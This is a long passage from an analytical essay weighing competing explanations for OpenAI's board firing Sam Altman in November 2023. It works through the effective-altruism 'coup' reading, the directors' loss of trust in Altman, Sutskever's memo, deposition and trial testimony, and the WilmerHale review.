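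The word "coup" often meant much less than this. Conway used it for a sudden removal and didn't mention ideology in his post. The CJR survey called the firing a "surprise coup", but also used "attempted coup" for Altman's reported effort to remove Toner from the board. The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, so the word was a metaphor, but it still made it sound as if reporters had established that there was a plot.

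More careful journalists wrote about a worldview. The New York Times said the vote showed how "a philosophical movement devoted to the fear of AI" had become unavoidable in the technology industry. McMillan and Seetharaman also wrote about a worldview, as did the Forbes column and Understanding AI, which said it was not suggesting anything improper about the directors' relationships with EA organizations. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* described a "religious schism" without mentioning effective altruism, and counted Altman among the believers.

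People could hold this view and still approve of the firing. The journalist David Goldman wrote that the directors feared OpenAI was building something like a nuclear bomb, and that firing Altman "may ultimately have been the logical solution". He objected to the abrupt and secretive way they did it.

The worldview version is the most plausible of the three because it requires no secret agreement, only that people act on what they believe. The directors' biographies alone can't confirm it, because nearly everyone at the top of OpenAI, including Altman, said that AI might be catastrophic. Confirming it would require knowing whether these directors would have kept a chief executive who was moving just as fast but whom they trusted, and nobody writing in November 2023 had the evidence to answer that.

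Khosla's op-ed in The Information is the clearest example of the complaint about business sense, although he blamed ideology too. He wrote that a title like Toner's could give a person "a false sense of understanding" of how entrepreneurs innovate, and that the best companies follow their founders' vision. He conceded that "abuse happens", but thought "the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones". His argument therefore doesn't depend on whether Altman was honest. If he is right, even a board with a sound complaint should usually be slow to remove a founder like Altman.

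The news site Semafor made a related argument that week, saying that the movement had a "strange detachment from practical expertise" and that its followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". According to an account that The Decoder summarized, Altman's side made a similar criticism without mentioning the movement, saying that some directors lacked experience and felt intimidated by their responsibilities. The hedge fund Third Point, a Microsoft shareholder, had already complained on 19 November of "stunningly poor governance".

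Inexperience can explain why the directors failed to warn Microsoft, prepare the staff or give an example of what Altman had done wrong, but not why they wanted him gone. The argument that effective altruism caused the firing because effective altruists are bad at business therefore leaves out the motive.

Many commentators mixed these claims. The newsletter Infonomena said that a "relatively inexperienced and potentially ideologically motivated board panicked", which suggests that there was no conspiracy. It later listed "a non-profit board coup" alongside air strikes on data centers among the measures that AI safety advocates supposedly wanted.

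### Why it was easy to believe

The directors' silence helped the EA explanation more than any evidence did. Toner declined to comment to Platformer, and The New York Times could not reach the other three. Meanwhile, Altman's supporters talked constantly. Investors briefed reporters, employees posted heart emojis, and dozens of people gathered at Altman's house in San Francisco. Platformer wrote that the board's silence had made Altman "the protagonist and hero of this story".

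The explanations the directors gave made little difference. In a second statement, quoted by The Nation, they blamed "Sam's behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board", again without an example. Sutskever then reportedly passed on two explanations to employees: that Altman had given two people the same project, and that he had told two directors different things about an employee. The reporter Kali Hays wrote that employees were not persuaded, and that the prevailing theory inside OpenAI was a straightforward coup by the board.

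Those examples were at least about candor, so they fit the directors' stated reason, but they failed because they sounded trivial. After waiting three days for a scandal, people heard a story about a duplicated assignment and concluded that the directors were hiding something bigger.

Few people outside the industry had heard of Toner or McCauley before 17 November. The writer John Loeber recalled that everyone on "Tech Twitter" first asked who was on the board, and then "who on earth are Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner?" A few minutes of searching turned up their ties to Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures. Nobody outside the company could look up what Altman had told his directors, so it was natural to build an explanation from those ties. But the fact that they were easy to find does not show that they caused the firing.

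An OpenAI spokesperson had earlier said, while Altman was chief executive, that "None of our board members are effective altruists." The statement might be defensible if it meant only that none of them used the label, but it looked like a cover-up to anyone who had just read that McCauley sat on the board of an EA charity. It later counted against the directors Altman had fallen out with.

The collapse of FTX a year earlier had also given people a story about effective altruists who wreck companies while claiming to save the world. The Wall Street Journal reported that the "specter of effective altruism" had hung over OpenAI's internal politics in the preceding months, so some people inside the company were apparently already suspicious. The comparison also suited investors, who stood to lose a great deal and wanted Altman back regardless of what he had told his board. They may still have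 been right about the directors, but they had little reason to look for an explanation that blamed Altman.

### Early dissent

Some reporters resisted the ideological explanation from the start. Over the first weekend, Eric Newcomer, who covers startups and venture capital, reported that some directors "genuinely felt Altman was dishonest and unreliable" and believed they could not oversee the company if they could not believe its chief executive. "He lost the trust of his board," Newcomer wrote. "We should take that seriously." Pixel Envy's blog post *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time* recommended his article as the most careful interpretation of the weekend. Newcomer's sources were anonymous too, but their account matched the board's public statements, unlike the safety theory.

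A few days later, The New York Times suggested another explanation. It reported that the directors had been fighting for more than a year, partly over who should fill the board's empty seats. The programmer Simon Willison linked to the story in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (Willison, 2023) and called it the first reporting he had seen that offered even "a glimmer of an explanation". The feud could have involved beliefs about AI, since each new director might tip the board's balance, or it could have been an ordinary struggle for control.

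Some critics accused the firing's opponents of conspiracy instead. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* blamed "a conspiracy of extremely rich people" for stripping power from a nonprofit whose decision they disliked, and named Khosla as one of the powerful men who had objected. Investors did press openly for Altman's return, but they did so after the firing, so their pressure could not explain why it happened.

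The most detailed rebuttal was Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, which the journalist Garrison Lovely published the day after Semafor's article. He thought that putting most of the blame on the movement was "a stretch". Semafor had counted D'Angelo among three directors with "deep ties" to effective altruism, but Lovely searched the movement's main online forum and found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. He accepted that Toner and McCauley had deep ties and that OpenAI's denial had been false. But he noted that two of the four people who fired Altman were senior executives of multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded, and asked whether the two effective altruists could somehow have passed their inexperience on to them.

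Lovely also thought that critics had the FTX comparison backwards. In April 2018, EA-aligned employees at Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, tried to force him out because they thought he was dishonest and reckless. They couldn't, so they resigned together and warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, which kept him on its US board until 2019. OpenAI's directors also cited concerns about their chief executive's honesty, but they had the power to remove him.

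## The directors' account: they could not trust what Altman told them

The directors who have explained the firing have consistently said they could no longer believe what Altman told them. The details missing in November 2023 came out over the next two and a half years, first in two interviews with Toner and then in testimony for *Musk v. Altman*.

Toner rejected one version of the EA reading soon after she left the board. She wrote on X that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that she told The Wall Street Journal on 7 December 2023 that the firing was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety. She declined to describe what Altman had done, so readers could not check her claim.

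She was much more specific in an episode of the podcast The TED AI Show released on 28 May 2024. She said Altman had spent years "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and "in some cases outright lying to the board". Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, also reported her saying that the directors had put up with this for so long because Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each incident. It took years, she said, before all four directors concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". She added that two executives told the board in October 2023 that they couldn't trust him either. Gizmodo reported that they had screenshots to support this.

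Toner and McCauley then testified in recorded depositions, which jurors watched in the second week of the trial. Toner said the directors had talked of "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", according to Global News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies in trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra. She described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from his behavior, and said the board was hearing that others at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty.

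When McCauley joined the board, she was "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's structure because its designers had meant it to resist pressure from investors. But she explained that it could work only if management kept the board informed. Part-time directors who can't rely on the chief executive's word have few other ways to find out what is going on. In her view, the board's whole job depended on good communication, though many onlookers had thought a breakdown in it was too minor a reason to fire Altman. A director could believe this without holding any particular view about the dangers of AI.

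The directors' account has stayed the same under oath and matches the board's announcement on the day of the firing, which is some evidence for it. But the directors also had a reason to prefer this account, since most people would accept lying to the board as a ground for dismissing a chief executive, and far fewer would accept building AI too quickly. A "pattern" with no single cause is also hard to test. It is best judged by the specific incidents, and the evidence for those varies a lot.

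### ChatGPT's launch

Toner's best-known example is that the board learned from Twitter in November 2022 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. According to Daily Journal, she later testified that the directors heard of the launch through social media, and that she was used to the board not knowing about things. Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness.

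Altman has not really disputed the point. In an interview soon after Toner's, he said that OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research release and that the model behind it, GPT-3.5, had already been available for about eight months. He also said he had talked a lot with the board about a release plan, which is not quite the same as telling the directors that this product would launch on this date. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a claim-by-claim online review, collects evidence that hardly anyone expected the launch to matter. Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

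So the claim appears to be true, but it shows only that Altman kept his directors poorly informed, not that he lied to them. According to the review, this would be clear misconduct only if Altman had broken some rule or expectation that the board had set, and no such rule has come to light. The launch also can't explain the timing of the firing, because the board kept Altman on for almost another year.

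### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Toner also said Altman never told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he "constantly" claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company. The fund invests in young AI companies and had $175 million, according to Entrepreneur. An undisclosed interest could have mattered a good deal because OpenAI restricted voting by directors with a financial stake.

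OpenAI had confirmed part of this before Toner spoke. In February 2024 it said it had put the fund in Altman's name because its own structure made that the quickest way to get started, and that it had always intended the arrangement to be temporary. It also said he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. Altman gave up control of the fund that April (Fortune, 2024).

Altman did legally own the fund. The evidence that he kept this from the directors is Toner's word on a podcast. No sworn testimony about it seems to have become public, nor have any minutes or emails showing what the directors knew. It is also unclear what he told them in private about his finances. In his best-known public statement, he told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, a narrower claim than the one Toner attributed to him. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that at the trial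 Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, attacked even that answer because Altman had not mentioned an indirect interest he held through another company. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and had stayed out of decisions where appropriate.

If OpenAI's explanation is right, Altman had little to gain by hiding his ownership of the fund, and he may not have thought to mention it. A board could still reasonably expect its chief executive to tell it that he owned a fund with the company's name on it.

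### What Altman said about McCauley

In October 2023, Altman tried to get Toner off the board after she co-wrote a paper that he thought harmed OpenAI. According to The New York Times, he called other directors and told them that McCauley wanted Toner to go. When they asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". If that is what happened, Altman lied to directors about one of their colleagues to change who sat on the board, which is worse than anything described in the complaints about ChatGPT and the fund.

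The press accounts differ in how directly they accuse Altman of lying. The Wall Street Journal wrote only that he had left one director with "a misleading perception" of what another thought. In The New Yorker, someone familiar with the board's discussions said that Altman had played the directors off against each other "by lying about what other people thought". All of these sources were anonymous, and *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* points out that the three reports could all come from the same two people, possibly Toner and McCauley themselves.

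Toner made the accusation under her own name on the podcast, saying that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out, but she didn't say what the lie was. The incident strengthened an opinion the directors were already forming, since she said they were by then "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him".

The directors reportedly compared notes on their conversations with Altman, but those notes are not public. There also seems to be no public sworn testimony about the incident from McCauley, who knows best what she said to Altman. Altman has answered only in general terms. The day after Toner's interview came out, he said he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with her recollection of events.

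Sutskever testified in his deposition that he had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and that "at least at one point" he had expressed support for it. So Altman did have some backing from one director when he went looking for votes against Toner. The evidence made public so far doesn't show whether he invented McCauley's support or read too much into something she said.

### Sutskever's memo

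The best written evidence for the directors' account is a 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner before the firing. In his deposition on 1 October 2025, he said the three had asked him for supporting material after discussing Altman with him. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots.

On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. He later confirmed that this was his view at the time, and told Molo that the action he had thought appropriate was "termination".

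Sutskever sent the memo by a disappearing link because he was worried that it might leak. When Molo asked what he had feared would happen if it did, he called it "a generalized concern". He said he hadn't sent it to Altman because, if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever wrote a similar memo criticizing Brockman and sent that to the board too.

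The passages that lawyers read out are mostly about how Altman managed senior people. Under the heading "Pitting People Against Each Other", Sutskever accused him of setting Daniela Amodei against Murati when Amodei worked at OpenAI. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's demand to run all of the company's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever also accused Altman of retaliating against Murati after she criticized him and of misleading her about a safety review. There was also a long-running quarrel involving Jakub Pachocki, the research director. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. This is probably the story of the duplicated assignment that employees heard after the firing and found so unconvincing.

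Sutskever wrote the memo before the firing, so the directors can't have made up the complaint about honesty afterward to cover for another motive. They might also have had other motives, but anyone who thinks "not consistently candid" was just a pretext has to explain why one director had secretly written 52 pages on the subject for three of the others.

The memo is less reliable as proof that Altman lied. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and he testified that he "fully believed the information that Mira was giving me." He hadn't checked several of the stories with the people involved. For example, he wrote that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out as its president for similar behavior. He got this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it.

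That story is doubtful. Toner repeated it as fact on the podcast, saying that Y Combinator had fired Altman, but Paul Graham, a co-founder of the firm who was directly involved, publicly denied it. Graham said Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI, and that Y Combinator asked him to choose one but would have been happy for him to stay. The Washington Post had earlier cited three anonymous people who said the firm asked him to leave, so there may have been more friction than Graham remembers.

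The memo is weaker evidence than its length suggests because one unhappy colleague supplied most of the incidents in it. Small incidents form a more convincing pattern when several people noticed them separately. The episode with Pachocki is stronger evidence because Sutskever was describing what Altman had said to him personally. But Sutskever was also the injured party in that dispute, and he had reportedly resented losing influence at the company.

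### Murati and other witnesses

Murati, who had supplied some of the memo's central complaints, made them herself in a recorded deposition that jurors heard on 6 May 2026. She said that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". According to Khaleej Times, she also said that he had sometimes been deceptive with her and others, that he had undermined her, and that he was "creating chaos".

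Murati was already unhappy with Altman's management more than a year before the board fired him. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document dated 30 September 2022, apparently shared with Altman, in which she wrote that "constant panic" was producing "chaos and churn". She asked him to bring his concerns directly to her so that she wouldn't hear about them from other people. The document is strong evidence that she was unhappy with how he managed, but much weaker evidence that he lied.

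Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and she described her concerns as "completely management related". This seems to conflict with Toner's podcast interview, in which Toner said that both of the executives who spoke to the board in October thought Altman was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI, and that they had since "tried to minimize what they told us". If Murati was one of those executives, as press reports suggested, then either she changed her mind or one of the two women has misdescribed the conversations. Murati's testimony supports what the directors said about Altman's behavior, but she knew about that behavior and still wanted to keep him.

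People outside the group of four have made similar complaints. Zilis said that several incidents while she was a director had made her worry about Altman's candor, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). The one she described at most length was a proposal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. It doesn't show dishonesty, because both men had disclosed their interests and stayed out of the vote. Geoffrey Irving, who worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years, wrote on social media that Altman had always been nice to him but "lied to me on various occasions".

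Zilis was close to Musk, Murati wanted Altman to stay, and Irving was a former employee. None of them took part in the vote to fire Altman. People with such different interests are unlikely to have complained about his honesty just to help the four directors, so their complaints make it more believable that the directors sincerely distrusted him.

### Why the directors kept quiet

Once the directors had decided to fire Altman, Toner said on the podcast, it was clear to them that he would do everything in his power to undermine the board if he had "any inkling" of their plans. So they told "essentially almost no one in advance" apart from their lawyers. Sutskever gave much the same reason for keeping the memo from Altman. They had some reason to fear this, since Altman had just been trying to remove one of the directors.

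This doesn't explain why they stayed silent after the firing, when Altman already knew and they badly needed to persuade the staff. The directors have said much less about that. In her first interview Toner declined to give specifics, and on the podcast she said she couldn't share all of her examples.

The risk of a lawsuit may have been one reason the directors hesitated to make public accusations that they would later have to prove. Toner told The Wall Street Journal that during the crisis a lawyer for OpenAI warned her that the firing might bring the company down and that she would be breaching her legal duties if she didn't resign at once. She considered this an attempt to intimidate her.

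The directors' evidence also came largely from executives who still worked at OpenAI and had spoken in confidence. The directors could hardly publish Murati's screenshots without exposing her, and by then she was their interim chief executive. Field reported Toner's testimony that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the board had contributed to the firing. Without her support, the board had nobody in management who could vouch for its reasons.

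Altman's side was less reserved. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Her account is secondhand, so it is weak evidence about the calls. If the reports were right, though, many employees first heard the firing explained by the two men who had been removed from the board.

### Altman's answer

Altman took the stand on 12 May 2026. Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman said he believed so. He accepted that people he had done business with had called him a liar. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that when asked whether he always told the truth, Altman replied that he was sure there were times in his life when he had not. Molo then named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley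 as witnesses who had sworn that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it.

Altman was firmer about the board. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports more of his answer. He said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" but that deceiving the directors "was never my intent". He would not concede that they had fired him for lying, and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

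Altman's denial is about his intentions, and much of what the directors described could be true even if he never meant to mislead them. Molo asked him if he tells people what he thinks they want to hear, whether or not it is true. Someone with that habit may never set out to deceive anyone, but colleagues who compare notes may still decide that they can't rely on him. The directors did not need to prove that Altman meant to mislead them to conclude that they could no longer supervise him.

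Altman also questioned whether the directors had been candid themselves. He told the jury he doubted that his lack of candor "was the full reason" for the firing and added that "they asked me to come back the next morning", according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). But the directors could have agreed to talk so soon after firing him without trusting him any more than before, because they were under heavy pressure that weekend from people who said the company would collapse without him. When the talks failed, they hired Shear. That night Murati texted Altman that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons" why he couldn't be chief executive.

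On the stand, he does not appear to have repeated his reported 2023 view that people influenced by effective altruism had taken over the board.

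## The outside investigation and the case that the board handled it badly

More than two years before Altman took the stand, lawyers from the outside firm WilmerHale questioned people on both sides and read the company's files. OpenAI's new board hired the firm on 8 December 2023, three weeks after the firing. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, the two new directors, oversaw the investigation through a special committee of the board. They interviewed several law firms before choosing WilmerHale, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023), and two of the firm's senior partners, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, led the work.

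The lawyers took three months and, according to OpenAI, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the prior board, its advisers, and OpenAI executives. Sutskever later testified that the lawyers had interviewed him. They investigated complaints the prior board had received and other issues they found themselves.

OpenAI announced the outcome on 8 March 2024 but did not release a full report, as O'Brien and Hadero of the Associated Press noted. It published a summary by the special committee, with only about 200 words on the findings. The public therefore has a client's account of what its own lawyers concluded, so the exact wording matters a lot.

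### What WilmerHale found

WilmerHale blamed the firing on "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the prior board. This finding is the core of the governance reading, but it doesn't settle who was at fault. Directors can stop trusting a chief executive because he lies to them, because they are too suspicious, or both. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, pointed out that the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust.

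The WilmerHale lawyers also examined the board's announcement of 17 November and concluded that it "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The only reason the board gave in that announcement was that Altman had not been consistently candid. So WilmerHale believed that the directors had given their real reason, which counts against the view that the complaint about candor was a cover for effective altruist aims. But the announcement would still have been an accurate account of the directors' reasons if they had sincerely misjudged Altman.

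WilmerHale found that the directors had expected the firing to ease "internal management challenges" and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. Sutskever's deposition is consistent with this: he said he hadn't expected employees to cheer, but hadn't expected them "to feel strongly either way". Within three days nearly all of them were threatening to quit. The directors' forecast was badly wrong, but it is evidence against the idea that they knowingly risked wrecking OpenAI for the sake of humanity. Toner's remark that the company's collapse could be consistent with the mission came after the firing, when executives confronted her with a danger the board had apparently not planned for.

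According to the summary, the board did not fire Altman over concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or what the company had told investors and customers.

The lawyers criticized how the directors had handled the firing. The board had acted on "an abridged timeframe", had not warned key stakeholders or made a full inquiry, and had given Altman no chance to respond to its concerns.

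According to O'Brien and Hadero, Taylor told reporters that day that WilmerHale had also concluded that the prior board "acted in good faith". That phrase isn't in the written summary, but it matters because directors who fire someone on a pretext are not acting in good faith. Taylor had just endorsed Altman and had little reason to flatter the people who fired him, though he may have wanted to avoid another public fight with them.

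### Permission to fire and a duty to fire

WilmerHale found that the directors had "acted within [their] broad discretion" when they fired Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This finding, the last in the summary, caused the most confusion.

The Japan Times (2024) reported that the investigation had "cleared" Altman of any wrongdoing that would have mandated firing him. This is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that he had done nothing wrong. Gerut wrote that OpenAI had absolved the board "while also finding that the board should not have fired Altman". According to the summary, the board didn't have to fire him, but the summary contains no finding that it shouldn't have.

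The two halves of the finding are consistent. A board has to remove a chief executive it catches stealing from the company. If it has only stopped believing what he tells it, it may remove him, but another board with the same evidence could reasonably keep him and watch him more closely. WilmerHale seems to have thought that OpenAI's directors were in the second situation. They had lost confidence in Altman, had reported this accurately, and were entitled but not obliged to fire him.

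The board deserves little credit for acting within its discretion, because OpenAI's directors could remove a chief executive for almost any reason connected with the mission. The finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal is not much of a defense of him either, since a chief executive can behave quite badly without forcing the board to fire him.

The finding that Altman's conduct did not "mandate" removal doesn't show that WilmerHale found no lies. The special committee never explained what it meant by "mandate", and a lawyer could easily think that misleading one director about another's opinion is a good reason to fire someone without thinking that it makes firing compulsory. The published wording is consistent with Altman having deceived his directors several times or having only been careless about keeping them informed.

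### A rushed decision

The governance reading can be true even if nobody was a liar or a zealot. On this account, the directors heard serious complaints from colleagues they trusted, believed them too easily and acted before checking them, so they had no findings to show staff, Microsoft or the press. Other people then supplied explanations for them, and effective altruism was the most readily available. A more experienced board might have checked the complaints and either found some of them weak and kept Altman, or found them strong and been able to prove it. Either outcome would probably have prevented the five-day crisis.

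The best witness for this view is Sutskever, who wanted Altman removed and wrote the memo arguing for it. In his deposition, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked him whether the process had been correct. "One thing I can say is that the process was rushed," he answered. He thought this was because "the board was inexperienced" and, when asked in what, said "in board matters".

Eddy then asked Sutskever about the people named in his memo. Sutskever had suggested that the directors talk to two of them, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He didn't know whether anyone had done so, and he had not discussed it with the other directors. He knew of no conversation between any director and Peter Welinder, whom the memo listed as a witness. Diane Yoon had attended meetings between Murati and Altman that the memo described, but Sutskever had not asked her about them. He said "It didn't occur to me" when Eddy asked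 why he hadn't spoken to any of these people.

For example, Sutskever wrote in the memo that Altman had lied to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release. The dispute concerned the model GPT-4 Turbo. All the screenshots in this part of the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever never asked Kwon what he had said, even though the accusation depended on it. In the deposition, Sutskever couldn't say whether the model had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had been for or against this. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. "But back then, I thought I knew it."

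He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and that secondhand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation". But he also said he had learned no new facts that changed his view. His testimony shows that he had not checked the accusation, but it does not show that the accusation was false.

Sutskever's testimony may be incomplete, because he could speak only about what he knew, and the other three directors may have asked questions without telling him. Toner has said that two executives complained to the board directly in October 2023, so the directors were not relying on the memo alone. Sutskever also had a financial interest in OpenAI, and it suited the company for him to call the board rushed and inexperienced. He put his stake at about $7 billion at the trial, according to Wang, and he said in the deposition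 that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. But his more specific admissions were embarrassing to him, and it is hard to see why he would have made them if they weren't true.

The directors' defense is that they needed secrecy, since each extra interview could have tipped Altman off. Sutskever told the jury that the situation was a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. The risk was real and may justify not telling Altman in advance, but it doesn't justify doing so little to test the complaints. The directors already had lawyers, who could have taken statements from the executives who had complained. They could also have suspended Altman while a law firm investigated, which would have removed his power without committing them to accusations they couldn't yet support. It's unclear whether the staff, who didn't accept the firing, would have accepted a suspension.

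The new board's reforms are indirect evidence for the governance reading. When OpenAI announced the end of the review, it also announced corporate governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, and an anonymous hotline for employees to report problems. Many large organizations already have all of these, but in 2023 complaints about OpenAI's chief executive reached its directors through private conversations, screenshots and a disappearing link. A stronger conflicts policy might also have prevented the confusion about who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

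Altman also objected at the trial to how the board had handled his removal, calling it an "incredible betrayal" that was "very public" and "very painful", Wang reported. When the review ended, he apologized for a dispute with a former director, presumably Toner, saying he could have handled it "with more grace and care".

### What Nadella heard from the directors

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the jury on 11 May 2026 that he had known nothing about the firing beforehand and that a director should have contacted him, since Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner". Afterward he talked to board members but couldn't get clear answers about their reasons. He said the board's performance was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

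According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft first worried that something serious lay behind the decision, such as fraud, a security risk or an ethical violation. That concern was reasonable, because Microsoft was selling products built on OpenAI's models and needed to know whether Altman had done something terrible. If the directors had been able to describe two or three well-documented lies, Nadella would have had to consider them before offering Altman a job.

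Nadella's complaint about the lack of warning is less persuasive. The directors owed Microsoft no notice under OpenAI's structure, and a call to Nadella might well have got back to Altman within the hour. But they no longer needed secrecy once Altman knew, and by then Nadella was asking for answers. They may have struggled to answer him partly because their complaint was about a pattern of small incidents, which is hard to explain over the phone to someone expecting a single serious offense.

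Nadella had a stake in the matter, since Microsoft was a defendant in the case and he had been ready to hire Altman and much of OpenAI's staff. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, said outside court that Nadella had been instrumental in getting Altman reinstated. Wang reported that Nadella denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft had been trying to stabilize OpenAI.

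Nadella also guessed at the directors' motives, saying that there may have been some "jealousies". The judge had told the lawyers to stay away from existential risk, so nobody was likely to ask Nadella about the directors' views on AI. Still, he had spoken to the directors during the crisis, and the motive he suggested was personal and had nothing to do with effective altruism.

### Objections to the review

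Some lawyers doubted the investigation early on. Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg Law in December 2023 that it "feels more like a showpiece", meant to restore the confidence of investors and employees. Jason de Bretteville, who advises boards, said companies like to use law firms for such work because attorney-client privilege protects whatever the lawyers find, and that publicizing the results is generally not in a company's interest. James Park, a law professor at UCLA, thought OpenAI might be an exception, because secrecy would make it look as if the company had "something to hide".

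The timing gave critics another reason for doubt, because Altman had been back at work for more than two weeks when WilmerHale started. The special committee eventually recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire him, and any other recommendation would have restarted a crisis that had nearly emptied the company. In *An OA update*, a forum post written before the result, a skeptic predicted that the investigation would exonerate Altman and thought that its scope had probably been too narrow from the start. O'Brien and Hadero also noted business ties to OpenAI, since D'Angelo's company Quora and Taylor's startup Sierra both ran chatbots that relied partly on its technology.

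Taylor and Summers defended the review in The Economist at the end of May 2024, after Toner and McCauley had criticized OpenAI there. They wrote that the prior board, including both women, had asked them to serve, and that commissioning an outside review was the first thing they did. They said Toner and McCauley had given the investigators "ample input", and regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had examined thoroughly. Sutskever's deposition gives them some support. When asked, he said he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence, although he felt "too removed" from the investigation to judge its integrity.

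This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Altman's friends picked the investigators. It is a weaker answer to the worry about pressure, because even independent directors could have seen that the company could easily survive only one recommendation.

Taylor and Summers also wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and "consistently collegial" with his managers, as Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported. This is a weak argument, because the question was how Altman had treated the previous board, and a man who has just lost his job for a lack of candor has a strong reason to be candid with the next one. Taylor and Summers said they did not accept the two women's claims about events at OpenAI, but the only incident they discussed in any detail was the launch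 of ChatGPT, and they made much the same points about it as Altman had.

The review was not a simple whitewash, though. The new board announced that the statement accusing Altman accurately described its predecessors' reasons, and that they had been entitled to fire him. A board that only wanted to vindicate Altman would have been unlikely to say either. These are the most believable parts of the summary, because the board had nothing obvious to gain by publishing them.

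If WilmerHale had found messages in which the directors coordinated with people in the effective altruism movement, the new board would also have had a strong motive to disclose them, since they would have shown that Altman was the victim of a conspiracy. The summary mentions no such messages. This is decent evidence that the company's files contained no sign of an effective altruist plot, but weaker evidence about what the directors said to each other on their own phones. A cautious lawyer might also have advised leaving out an accusation that could lead to a lawsuit.

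Taylor said the board had concluded "unanimously" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI. That board included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman four months earlier. He may have decided that the evidence was weaker than he had thought, or that, whatever Altman had done, nobody could remove him a second time.

The summary doesn't help establish whether Altman lied. In a joint statement that O'Brien and Hadero quoted, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", so WilmerHale had heard the accusation from two of the people who made it. OpenAI has not disclosed which incidents the lawyers examined, whom they believed or what they made of Sutskever's memo. It isn't clear that a full written report exists, because the summary mentions only that the lawyers briefed the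 special committee several times.

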